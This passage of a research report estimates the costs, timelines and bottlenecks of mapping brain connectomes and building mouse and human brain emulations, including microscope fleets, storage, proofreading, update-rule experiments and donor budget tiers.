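The essay's appendix has a lower figure for the one-year scan, of $1–2 billion plus consumables. This includes $0.8–1.6 billion for microscopes, based on the price of components ($50,000–100,000 per instrument) instead of finished machines. It also allows for 1,000–2,000 workers to process the tissue. The brain would be cut into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling. This handling would take 900–1,500 person-years and cost $135–225 million, at Schons's employment cost of $150,000 per person-year.

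The appendix deserves less weight than the main text, since the author says an AI model wrote most of it, and some of its figures are wrong. It lists 6.5 hours as the time to image each block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Even a microscope 56 times as fast would need about five days per block, which is why the scan needs 16,000 microscopes. The appendix also makes the job look harder than it is by overstating the size of the expanded blocks. A block expanded 16-fold would measure 16 millimetres a side, not 16 centimetres, and fill four millilitres, not four litres. The whole brain would make about five cubic metres of gel.

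Both versions leave out major costs:

- The estimate has no budget for developing the microscope it assumes, which nobody has built yet.
- The 16,000 microscope-years cover a single stain. The essay acknowledges that extra rounds to identify receptors would multiply the cost. Three or four rounds would raise the microscope bill for a one-year scan to $8–16 billion.
- The estimate has no allowance for maintaining the light microscopes, although the one for electron microscopes does.
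- The appendix gives no figure for gels, antibodies and other consumables. Every $1,000 spent per block would add $1.2 billion.
- Cutting the brain into blocks creates about 3.6 square metres of cut surface. A fibre ten centimetres long would cross roughly a hundred of these cuts, and software would have to match the ends each time.
- Practice on mice, failed specimens and buildings would all cost extra.

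Handling could also take far more labour than the appendix allows for. If each round covered the same depth as in LICONN's deepest test, a one-millimetre block would need about 60 rounds of imaging and slicing, and the human brain about 70 million. Robots would have to do nearly all of this. Microscope supply is another limit, since manufacturers make only a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal models a year, according to the appendix.

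### Storage and computing

Disks for a mouse brain are cheap, but a human brain needs 2,400 times as many. Collins and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain with voxels of 18 nanometres a side would produce 206 exabytes of raw images. The hard disks to store them would cost $2.3 billion at the 2023 price. With LICONN's voxels, there would be about 500 exabytes of data and the disks would cost $5.5 billion. At 10 nanometres a side, the data would reach 1.2 zettabytes and the disks would cost $13 billion.

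Compression could make storage a minor expense. Shrinking LICONN's images 128-fold would cut the disk bill to about $43 million. Researchers achieved that ratio on electron microscope images without much harm to segmentation, but the same ratio may not work for light microscopy. The essay estimates that keeping 10 exabytes in the cloud would cost $2.4 billion a year, compared with $100–500 million to buy hardware of the same capacity.

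A one-year scan would also produce about 16 terabytes of data a second. Schons gives a rate of more than 100 gigabytes a second for the data centres of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so the scan's rate would be about 160 times as high. The project would have to compress the images as they came off the microscopes.

By Schons's figures, segmentation may cost more than the microscopes, although the essay treats this computing as small compared with the equipment. Schons estimates that segmenting a mouse brain would take 1,000 processors one to two years. Scaling by volume gives 2.4–4.8 million processor-years for a human brain. At the essay's cloud price of $2 per processor-hour, this comes to $42–84 billion. Finishing in a year would require 6–12% of the global AI computing capacity that the essay projects for the end of 2026.

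This cost could fall quickly. If methods and chips improved another hundredfold, roughly as much as segmentation sped up between 2022 and 2025, it would be $420–840 million. A donor planning a human scan would therefore do better to delay the computing than the tissue work, provided the project could afford to store the images until then.

### What free software would leave to pay for

At present, the cost of proofreading would far exceed all these costs. Experts took more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours and cost $3 trillion at $10 an hour. Collins and colleagues describe a program called RoboEM, whose developers estimated that it corrects segmentations about as accurately as people at a four-hundredth of the cost. If that held across a whole brain, proofreading would still cost $7.5 billion.

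The table adds up the costs other than proofreading for a five-year scan with one stain, assuming that proofreading software becomes perfect and costs nothing to run. The first column uses the light-sheet designs by Wang, Chakraborty and Prince with today's computing costs. The second uses the hypothetical fast microscope, 128-fold compression and computing that is 100 times cheaper.

| Item | Existing designs and computing | Optimistic case |
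|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | $8–31 billion | $560–800 million |
| Handling tissue | $135–225 million | $135–225 million |
| Disks | $5.5 billion | $43 million |
| Segmentation computing | $42–84 billion | $420–840 million |
| Total | about $55–120 billion | about $1.2–1.9 billion |
| Cost per neuron | $0.65–1.40 | 1.3–2.2 cents |

The first total is close to $1 per neuron and to Schons's $100 billion. The second is slightly above the $1 billion target, and it excludes consumables, maintenance and the other omitted costs. Mapping a human brain for about $1 billion therefore requires automated proofreading, a microscope that doesn't exist, and another hundredfold fall in the cost of segmentation.

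More capable AI might help with both, but people or machines would still have to preserve, cut, expand, stain and image more than a litre of tissue. According to the essay, the chemical steps would take at least several weeks, however much equipment a project buys. Faster scanning also costs more, since a three-month scan needs four times as many microscopes as a one-year scan.

X-ray imaging could change these figures more than better software would. X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so an X-ray method would need far fewer cuts. Zanichelli and colleagues report that X-ray teams have imaged whole brains finely enough to see individual cells. They also report that separate work has reached a resolution below 40 nanometres, enough to see synapses, but only under specialized laboratory conditions.

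## From a wiring map to a working emulation: the remaining costs

A connectome alone is not enough to run an emulation, so the program would also have to pay for recordings of neural activity, research into how neurons change, and the computers that run the model. These costs are harder to estimate than the cost of scanning because nobody yet knows which measurements an emulation needs.

### What a connectome leaves out

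The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a neuron that fires, shows where the gaps are:

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

Here *V* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and *V*₀ is its resting value. Each *sᵢ* is the signal from another neuron, and *wᵢ* is the strength of that connection, positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and it drifts back to rest at a speed that depends on *τ*. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

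A connectome shows which neurons connect, and so which connection strengths are not zero. The number and size of the synapses give a rough idea of each strength, but the actual strength also depends on receptors that electron microscopes can't identify. The threshold and *τ* are missing altogether, because they depend on channels in the cell membrane. More realistic models have many more unknowns. Schons puts a fairly simple digital neuron at 100 to 10,000 parameters, and a detailed one can easily have 50,000.

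Modellers adjust these values until the model's activity matches recordings from living animals. With too little data, several incompatible sets of values can match equally well.

Neurons also communicate through neuropeptides and other chemicals that spread beyond the synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and that biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In one experiment, researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted, because some signalling bypassed the synapses. This helps explain why models of the worm's 300 neurons still reproduce only basic behaviours, 40 years after its connectome appeared. Data on the worm's membrane channels are also scarce, so the best-known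 worm model, OpenWorm, uses many values from other species.

The last gap is the update rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to days. A connectome contains the results of past changes but not the rules for future ones. A model without them can respond to events for a short time, but it can't form new memories.

### Recording and mapping the same animal

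The best data for fitting a model come from an aligned dataset, which combines a recording of neural activity with a connectome of the same animal. The most complete example comes from a six-day-old zebrafish larva studied by a team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus. The team recorded about 70,000 neurons while the fish responded to moving patterns, flashes and other stimuli, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the project took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

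The connectome was still unfinished in 2026. The project's web page, Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, estimates that the brain has about 140,000 neurons and that proofreading requires about 35 years of labour, or half an hour per neuron, the same rate as in the fly. The team planned to share a fairly complete draft by the end of July. Other laboratories can request access but must agree not to submit papers on the data before December 2027. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) describes work already using the dataset to test proposed circuits for motor control and for a reflex that steadies the eyes.

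Even this dataset has large gaps. The 70,000 recorded neurons are only half the number Janelia counted, and the microscope captured them about once a second, too slowly to detect individual spikes. Other small animals are even harder to record. In worms, the best recordings cover about half the neurons, or less than a third if the worm can move freely. In adult flies, recordings that distinguish individual cells cover about 1% of the brain.

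Money alone won't extend this method to mammals, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. The largest mouse recordings follow one million neurons at about 20 frames a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons's target for a whole mouse brain is 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. By Schons's count, recording rates have risen 1,000-fold in 40 years, so at that pace it would take nearly another 40 to reach the target. In the guide to emulation models, he acknowledges that whole-brain recording in mice may never happen.

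### What the fly models have shown

Fly models are the best test so far of how much of an animal's behaviour its wiring alone can explain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at UC Berkeley turned the adult female fly's connectome into a network of about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons with 50 million connections. The team used software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter, made from electron microscope images, to decide which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. They gave all the neurons the same electrical properties.

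The team then activated the taste neurons that respond to sugar, and activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. A similar test reproduced a circuit for cleaning the antennae. Shuffling the connection strengths changed the activity considerably, which suggests that the real wiring mattered. Schons considers the match with recordings from real flies reasonable, but points out that the team silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response.

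In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported Eon's claim to have linked a complete brain emulation to a body. The announcement in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* credited the 2024 model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy, but that figure can apply only to the few behaviours the model covers.

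Eon's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. For example, virtual food activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Some control steering, while others control forward speed, grooming or feeding.
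4. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate walking flies, turn these commands into movements of the body's 87 joints.

The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It also added an existing model of the fly's visual system, but calls the model's activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, so the virtual fly will not learn to avoid bitter food no matter how often it tastes it.

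The quickest rebuttal came from Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a worm's 300-neuron connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. Walking is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that a random network connected to the body the way Eon's model was might walk too, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its model was any better. Shiu partly agreed, saying the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

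The criticism applies more to the walking than to the feeding. Trained controllers produce the leg movements, whereas the 2024 model linked sugar to the feeding neurons without a body or trained controllers. So there is good evidence that wiring explains some short, reflex-like responses. Eon cautions that its demonstration does not prove that structure is enough to recover everything a fly does.

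### Budgets and dates by species

Schons gives a budget and a date for each stage. He estimates that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the wait could be ten years longer for a mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for a human. The last column applies these error bars.

| Animal | Budget | Date | With the error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a million neurons (fly, larval fish) | About $100 million | 3–8 years, or 2029–2034 | Not given |
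| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | $10 billion, 2040s |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Hundreds of billions, late 2060s to late 2090s |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they depend on the small-animal project succeeding first. The estimates are based on conversations with experts and on technological trends. State of Brain Emulation's *Press & Media* page gives a somewhat higher figure for small animals, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and says faithful models are "potentially within the decade".

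The $100 million would pay for a production line to record and map several insects or young fish and add molecular labels, and for studies of learning and non-neuronal cells. If each aligned dataset cost as much as the first zebrafish's, the money would buy fewer than ten, although Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper.

Schons budgets $180–340 million for a first mouse connectome, which leaves $660–820 million of the $1 billion for everything else. The human figures look inconsistent, because Schons prices a human emulation at tens of billions of dollars but the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. This is probably because the connectome figure assumes current prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation would come two decades later.

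The required fall in price is large but conceivable. If the emulation cost $30 billion and the connectome took up the same share of the budget as in the mouse (18–34%), the map would have to cost $5–10 billion, a twentieth to a tenth of Schons's current estimate. To get there by the late 2040s, the price would have to halve every five or six years, which is close to the historical pace for the cost per neuron. Without that fall, the emulation could stay within budget only if somebody else had already paid for the equipment, or if modellers could manage with a partial map.

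These budgets also pay for an emulation of a generic brain. Schons expects the first models to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any one person's memories or personality. Copying a particular person would be a further step, and he gives no price for it.

Donors who want to change the assumptions can use the Guesstimator, an online calculator released with the survey, which breaks down a project's cost by species and imaging method. Zanichelli and colleagues have published every formula, input and unit, so a critic can replace a single number instead of arguing about the total. However, the inputs that matter most are still guesses about steps that nobody has yet carried out on a mammal.

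Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as its recent progress might suggest. Much of the work involves handling tissue, and the steps have to happen in order, so with faster software the work would still be held up at other steps. He also warns that a discovery could lengthen the schedule, for instance that modelling a neuron requires hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

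### The price of update rules

The essay behind the $4 billion figure for a human scan also tries to estimate the cost of the update rules, which govern how synapses change. It argues that an emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. One with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person under the long-term influence of a drug. Benzodiazepines, for example, impair memory, and antidepressants change how people process emotions, even though neither quickly changes the brain's wiring.

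Researchers can't simply watch the synapses change in an intact brain, because the microscopes that resolve synapses in detail require dead tissue. The essay proposes growing neurons in dishes instead. Each measurement would involve the following steps:

1. Grow a neuron of a known type from stem cells for one to three months, until it has working synapses.
2. Stimulate it with light or electricity in a chosen chemical environment.
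3. After a set time, preserve it chemically.
4. Stain its molecules and image them, which takes 15 to 60 minutes of microscope time.

Each measurement costs $30–100 and destroys the neuron, so it shows the result at only one moment. The next table scales this up to a campaign lasting about a year.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Automated culture systems | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | About $5 million |
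| 1 million | 60 | 5 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |

A microscope that spends half an hour on each neuron can measure about 17,000 a year, so making a million measurements in a year would take about 60 microscopes. The equipment costs $20–40 million and supplies cost about $50 million. The essay rounds the total up to $100 million, which leaves little room for salaries. The estimate comes from the mostly AI-written appendix and is best treated as a guide to how costs scale.

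Which row of the table applies depends on how much the rules vary with circumstances, which nobody knows. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron that matter. A million measurements would allow 1,000 for each type, enough to test each combination of ten input patterns, ten chemical environments and ten points in time once. If a second chemical changed the result and needed testing at ten levels, the total would rise to ten million. A third would bring it to 100 million. Researchers can avoid most of this growth by testing the chemicals one at a time, but only if the chemicals act independently.

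The number of measurements could also fall if a few general rules covered many types of neuron. Finding out whether they do would take experiments, which would have to show that rules learned in a dish also hold in a brain, where neurons have different neighbours and patterns of activity.

A computer simulation that tracks individual molecules in a small part of a neuron from moment to moment might replace 10 to 100 laboratory measurements. But by the essay's estimate, each simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million with current methods, so laboratory measurements are cheaper in most cases. Better algorithms could make simulation the cheaper option.

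Whichever method proves cheaper, the program would have to pay for most of this work only once, since people differ more in their wiring than in their update rules. It is unclear how much of this work Schons's budgets include. His small-animal project would study learning, but adding a full campaign of a million measurements would double its cost, and a campaign of 100 million would cost five to ten times as much as his whole mouse project.

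### The cost of running the model

Running a mouse model would be cheap. Schons estimates that the simplest version would need about 20 graphics processors, which would cost $40 an hour at a cloud price of $2 an hour each. The number of processors depends more on memory than on speed. The model takes up one to two terabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that a recent processor fast enough to do all the calculations holds only 288 gigabytes.

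Schons puts the figure for a human brain at 20,000 processors, again with very simple neurons. The 2024 simulation in China used 14,012 processors and still ran far slower than a real brain, mostly because the processors had to wait for data from one another. The team estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one of its members and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the true number.

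The essay that priced the update rules also arrives at 20,000 processors, but for a much more detailed model. Its estimate of $40,000 an hour depends on a chain of assumptions:

- **Detail.** Each neuron has five compartments, and the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Updating all 170 trillion synapses at every step would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 209,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Moving the data in and out of memory would raise that to at least 400,000.
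- **Skipping idle synapses.** Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of those updates change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, the total work might fall 10- to 50-fold. Nobody has tested this across thousands of processors.
- **Memory.** With the extra data needed for learning, the synapses would fill about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need about 44,000 of them.
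- **Pruning.** Deleting the weakest synapses might shrink the model to about two petabytes, or 25,000 processors, which the essay rounds down to 20,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning.

At $2 an hour each, 20,000 processors cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The essay's range is $20,000–80,000 an hour, the top of which assumes no pruning. If the program also had to update idle synapses, the cost would be $0.8–2 million an hour. The emulation would think at about human speed, or perhaps five times as fast. Adding processors would not speed it up much further, because they all have to exchange data before each step.

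### Can structure and molecules predict function?

The largest uncertainty in the mammal budgets is whether modellers can manage without recording neural activity in most of the brain. Schons expects that for large brains, modellers will have to infer each neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which researchers can measure in dead tissue. If that works, most of the data for a human emulation could come from scanning; otherwise, it would require recordings that nobody knows how to make.

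The best evidence in favour comes from the fly. Besides the feeding and grooming results, a model of the fly's motion vision predicted neural activity across 64 cell types from their connections and the task they perform. Molecular data seem to help too. In 2026, a team at Janelia recorded activity across the brains of zebrafish larvae and identified genes active in the same neurons. Neurons that expressed matching genes tended to have more similar activity.

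The best evidence against inferring function from structure comes from the worm, where signals often depart from the wiring diagram. Turaga objects more generally that connectomes don't capture the electrical properties of neurons or the chemicals that modulate them. Molecular labels could supply some of this information, but nobody has shown which labels are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, and Schons calls it speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

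An experiment in a small animal could largely settle the dispute. Researchers would record neural activity in several fish or flies, including how it changes when they use light to switch particular neurons on or off. They would then map the wiring and important molecules of the same animals. They would use the data from most of the animals to fit a general model that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Finally, they would give the model only the maps of the remaining animals and compare its predictions with the recordings.

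The comparison would need controls. The team should repeat the test with shuffled wiring because, as Brunton's walking fly shows, a flexible enough model can produce realistic output from almost any network. Leaving out one molecular label at a time would show which ones a mammal project has to pay for. The switching experiments matter because two models can predict ordinary activity equally well and still make different predictions about what happens when a neuron is silenced.

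No zebrafish dataset so far is sufficient. The aligned fish has both wiring and activity data, but it is a single animal, and electron microscopy shows little of its molecular make-up. Fish1, released by Harvard University and Google, has wiring and labels that mark some cells as excitatory or inhibitory, but no matching activity. The Janelia gene study recorded activity and molecules, but not synaptic wiring. Schons thinks a series of increasingly large studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, could show what data is needed to emulate a mammal.

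A good result in fish might not carry over to mammals, whose neurons are larger and more varied. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex allows a partial check, because researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons for roughly two hours before scanning it. But many of the inputs to those neurons come from outside the cube, so a wrong prediction could result from missing wiring data rather than missing molecular data.

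Update rules are harder to test in any species. A connectome shows the brain only at the moment of death, so researchers can't map an animal and then watch it learn. They would have to compare the model's learning with that of other animals given the same training. This could confirm that the model learns like a typical fish, but not that it learns like the one they scanned.

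## What a donor could buy at each budget, and how much sooner

On Schons's mouse budget, a donor needs at least $180 million to obtain one mouse connectome. Smaller sums buy instruments, methods, pilot data or work on small animals. The lowest price in the table comes from a grant awarded to the neuroscientist Davi Bock, described in the University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology*. The highest comes from a proposal by Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, *How to obtain a complete human connectome at synaptic resolution* (2026).

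| Budget | What it might buy | Duration | Source of the price | What must go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10–20 million | A shared electron microscopy centre, or one larval fish with matching activity and wiring data | 5 years or more | Bock's grant; the first such fish | Outside researchers supply good samples; somebody pays for the fish's proofreading |
| $30–50 million | 10–15 mm³ of mouse brain, or a team developing one mapping method | 5–7 years | The Harvard-led hippocampus grant; average spending on such teams | Software does most of the correcting; the method works on far larger samples |
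| $100–150 million | Five small-mammal connectomes, or an emulation of a fly or larval fish | 5 years; 3–8 years | IFP; Schons | Fast microscopes and almost no proofreading; good recordings from many small animals |
| $1 billion | A mouse emulation | Until the 2030s or 2040s | Schons | Modellers can infer most neurons' activity from structure and molecules |
| $10–20 billion | One human connectome | About 10 years | Helmstaedter | Much faster electron microscopes and automated correction |

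Only the first two rows are based on money that funders have actually committed.

### What tens of millions have bought so far

Bock's five-year grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays his team to design and build a shared facility, the National Connectomics and Ultrastructure Volume Observatory. About $16 million goes to Bock in Vermont and $3 million to the University of California San Diego, according to Flavin (2026), in *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory*. San Diego will help prepare samples and process data.

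The observatory is for scientists without access to fast electron microscopes. Its subjects include mouse brains, shark eyes and a parasite, but no complete mouse connectome is planned. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes Bock as preferring smaller, comparative projects to another "Mount Everest". In 2025 he said of mapping a whole mouse brain, "It's totally doable, and I think it's worth doing," as quoted in University of Vermont's *Bock Comments on 3D Mouse Brain Map in New York Times Article*.

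Even less money can pay for a test of one critical step. The Allen Institute has a $4.3 million grant to study cell types using LICONN, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards. One of the grant's aims is 16-fold expansion of pieces of brain larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the current size limit. If that works, a whole-brain project would need to cut the brain fewer times.

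E11 Bio shows what a donor can get by funding a team to develop a method. It is a focused research organization (FRO), a time-limited non-profit with a full-time team, set up to build one scientific tool or dataset. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) puts the usual budget of an FRO at $50–100 million over five to seven years. But Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio, has put $400 million into a dozen FROs, an average of about $33 million each. This is only a rough guide to what E11 Bio has cost.

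E11 Bio started in 2021, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*. Payne and colleagues announced that it had released its barcoding materials, protocols and data from the mouse hippocampus by October 2025. Payne had promised the first paper for early 2025, so it came roughly half a year late. He also predicted a whole mouse connectome by the end of 2029. The plan was for the imaged volume to grow tenfold a year, which would have taken it from the pilot's 0.01 cubic millimetres to 1 cubic millimetre by now. The reconstruction in E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* is still the size of the pilot and shows only some of the neurons.

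An FRO founded in 2021 would normally close between 2026 and 2028, before E11 Bio's target date for the mouse. A donor might therefore have to pay for an extension or a successor.

The table omits the $30 million price for a mouse connectome because that figure is an average over five brains, not the price of the first. But if another funder builds a working facility, $30–90 million might pay for an additional mouse connectome.

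### The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative

The most detailed proposal at the $100–150 million level is the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, which Marblestone and Payne drafted for IFP. A new FRO would spend $150 million over five years: $50 million on microscopes, robots and storage, and $100 million on staff, supplies, cloud computing and maintaining the data.

It would map five brains from four species, chosen for their contrasting social behaviour:

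- one male and one female laboratory mouse;
- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous bonds;
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and more closely related to primates;
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies.

The team would use expansion microscopy and protein barcodes, with some electron microscopy to check the results. Marblestone and Payne set these milestones:

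1. In the first year, the team installs the microscopes, tests its tissue preparation and releases images of about 10 cubic millimetres.
2. By the end of the second year, it delivers a fully segmented connectome of the male mouse, labelled with cell types and the major neurotransmitters.
3. In the third year, it labels the circuits involved in reward and releases an online viewer.
4. In the fourth year, it adds the three other species and holds a public event where AI safety researchers look for recurring circuits.
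5. In the fifth year, it finishes the datasets, opens the facility to outside users who cover their own costs, and plans follow-up work with government agencies.

The milestones give no date for the female mouse.

The second-year deadline leaves about a year to image the male mouse. Doing this with LICONN as demonstrated would take 330–390 microscopes costing at least $66 million, which is more than the whole equipment budget. The light-sheet designs by Chakraborty and Prince would cost $16–27 million for the same job, but nobody has tried them on tissue expanded 24-fold. The plan therefore depends on a new combination of microscope and chemistry working almost immediately.

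By contrast, Schons's budget puts the cost of five mouse-sized brains at $300–700 million. On those figures, $150 million would just cover the low estimate for equipment and development, leaving nothing for mapping a brain. Marblestone and Payne could still be right, especially if E11 Bio has done most of the development by the time the program starts. But if they are wrong, a donor who commits exactly $150 million would have no spare money to cover the extra cost.

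### Government interest and a privately funded version

Marblestone and Payne asked Congress for $30 million a year, to be spent through NSF. No funder seems to have taken up the initiative by December 2026, but in July a White House report recommended a "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping mammalian brains, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*. Such mapping needs "not a student on a three-year cycle, but a sustained engineering team", according to the report, as quoted by Neurotech Futures.

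The accompanying budget guidance, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), is less encouraging. It lists national missions in AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors, but not in connectomics. It does include neuroscience among the biological sciences that agencies should support.

The closest public funding source is NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative, which offers full-time teams funding tied to milestones. NSF's call for new sensing and imaging tools mentions sensors that could track single cells' activity across a whole brain. A project to develop such sensors could help supply the recordings that emulation lacks, even if it never produced a connectome.

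The proposal relies on NSF's contracting powers, so a private donor would need to change its legal form. An independent non-profit could do the work, with E11 Bio as a precedent. The payment schedule should also change, because buying all the equipment in the first year would bring that year's cost to about $70 million, more than twice the annual grant that Marblestone and Payne requested.

Buying only what the pilot needs would be safer. At LICONN's speed, eight microscopes could image 10 cubic millimetres in just under a year (10 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 microscope-years) and would cost $1.6–4 million. With $20 million for a year's operating costs, the total would be less than $25 million. Researchers could image a long strip of tissue and count the errors in tracing centimetre-long axons. The donor would release the rest of the money only if the error rate and the cost of correction were low enough.

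A donor mainly interested in emulation would also want recordings of neural activity, which the initiative's comparison of species does not include. Mapping two or three mouse brains with partial recordings might help modellers more than mapping five brains without any. The donor should set money aside to host the data after the team disbands.

### A billion dollars or more

Schons expects $1 billion to buy a mouse emulation, but only if a $100 million project on small animals succeeds first. A donor could instead spend the $1 billion on mapping mouse brains. After paying for equipment and development, the donor could map 8 to 28 brains at Schons's marginal costs.

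The best-known precedent at this scale is the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with about €1 billion for a decade. It took on goals related to those of the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. In his guide to emulation models, Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but notes that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain began long before anyone had a complete fly connectome, so its difficulties are weak evidence about today's imaging methods. They do suggest that a donor should make a sum this large conditional on tests that a project can fail.

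For $10–20 billion, Helmstaedter proposes to map a human connectome within a decade. As Neurotech Futures describes it, technicians would preserve a donated brain soon after death and divide it into about 50,000 blocks, each 3–5 millimetres across. Thousands of multi-beam electron microscopes would then image thin slices of the blocks for 5 to 10 years. Software would trace the neurons as the images came in, and the team would then delete the images, keeping only a few dozen petabytes of wiring data. Helmstaedter wants a broad ethical discussion first, including about how to obtain suitable brains.

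Deleting the images solves the storage problem, but then nobody could retrace the neurons later with better software. The blocks are larger than the one-millimetre cubes in the $4 billion estimate, so fibres would cross fewer cuts.

If "thousands" means 5,000 microscopes running for ten years, they would have to be about 20 times as fast as the 61-beam system that imaged human cortex, because they provide 50,000 microscope-years and that system would need about a million. At $4 million each, 5,000 microscopes would also cost $20 billion, the top of the proposed range. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gave an earlier estimate of 50,000 microscopes running for a decade, ten times as many.

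### What more money can speed up

The time a project takes can be written as

*t* = *s* + *W*/*m*

where *W* is the work in microscope-years, *m* is the number of microscopes and *s* is the time for steps that extra microscopes can't shorten. Doubling *m* halves the imaging time but leaves *s* unchanged.

The table applies this to a human scan of 16,000 microscope-years, the most optimistic figure for light microscopy.

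| | Scan in one year | Scan in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Purchase cost | $2.8–4 billion | $11–16 billion |
| Workers handling tissue | 1,000–2,000 | 4,000–8,000 |
| Tissue blocks in preparation at once | 6,500 | 26,000 |
| Raw data per second | 16 terabytes | 64 terabytes |

The faster scan costs an extra $8–12 billion for microscopes and saves nine months, or roughly $1 billion per month saved. If developing and testing the method takes five years first, the total time falls only from 6 years to 5.25. The larger fleet makes more sense for a program that plans to scan several brains. A fleet of 64,000 microscopes could scan four brains a year, at the same equipment cost per brain as the smaller fleet.

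Imaging a mouse brain quickly could be cheap. If somebody combined LICONN's image quality with ExA-SPIM's speed, 28 microscopes costing $5–7 million could do it in three months. The team would then spend most of its time on other steps.

Many of those steps have to happen in order. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each block of tissue spends four to five days in preparation and imaging, mostly waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. Growing neurons for experiments on update rules adds months. The paper also suggests scanning and emulating at least one complete mouse brain before attempting a human one, because a scan destroys the brain and can't be repeated if it misses an important molecule.

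Money can shorten development by letting a team try several things at once. Testing three staining recipes for six months each takes 18 months in sequence but six in parallel. But however much money the team has, it can't start the next round of tests until the first results arrive. The author thinks that even with superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment, a first human emulation would take six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

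A different imaging method could save more time than a larger fleet. Zanichelli and colleagues describe SYNAPSE, an X-ray collaboration that hopes to image 0.2 cubic millimetres a second. At that speed, a mouse brain would take about 40 minutes, but the planned resolution of 300 nanometres is too coarse to show synapses. Expanding the brain 16-fold in each dimension before scanning would in theory improve the resolution to about 19 nanometres. The expanded brain would have 4,096 times the volume, so the scan would take about four months on one X-ray beamline, if the speed held up in expanded tissue. The same scan of a human brain would take nearly 800 years.

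X-ray imaging could also leave people with fewer errors to fix, because many of these errors occur where the tissue was cut, according to NINDS's *X-ray nanotomography for scalable connectomics*.

### Who could do the work

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation. If half of a program's operating costs go on wages, at Schons's figure of $150,000 a person, Marblestone and Payne's initiative would employ about 67 people. A billion dollars spent over ten years, half of it on wages, would employ about 330, equal to about two-thirds of the existing field. A $10 billion program would need around 3,300.

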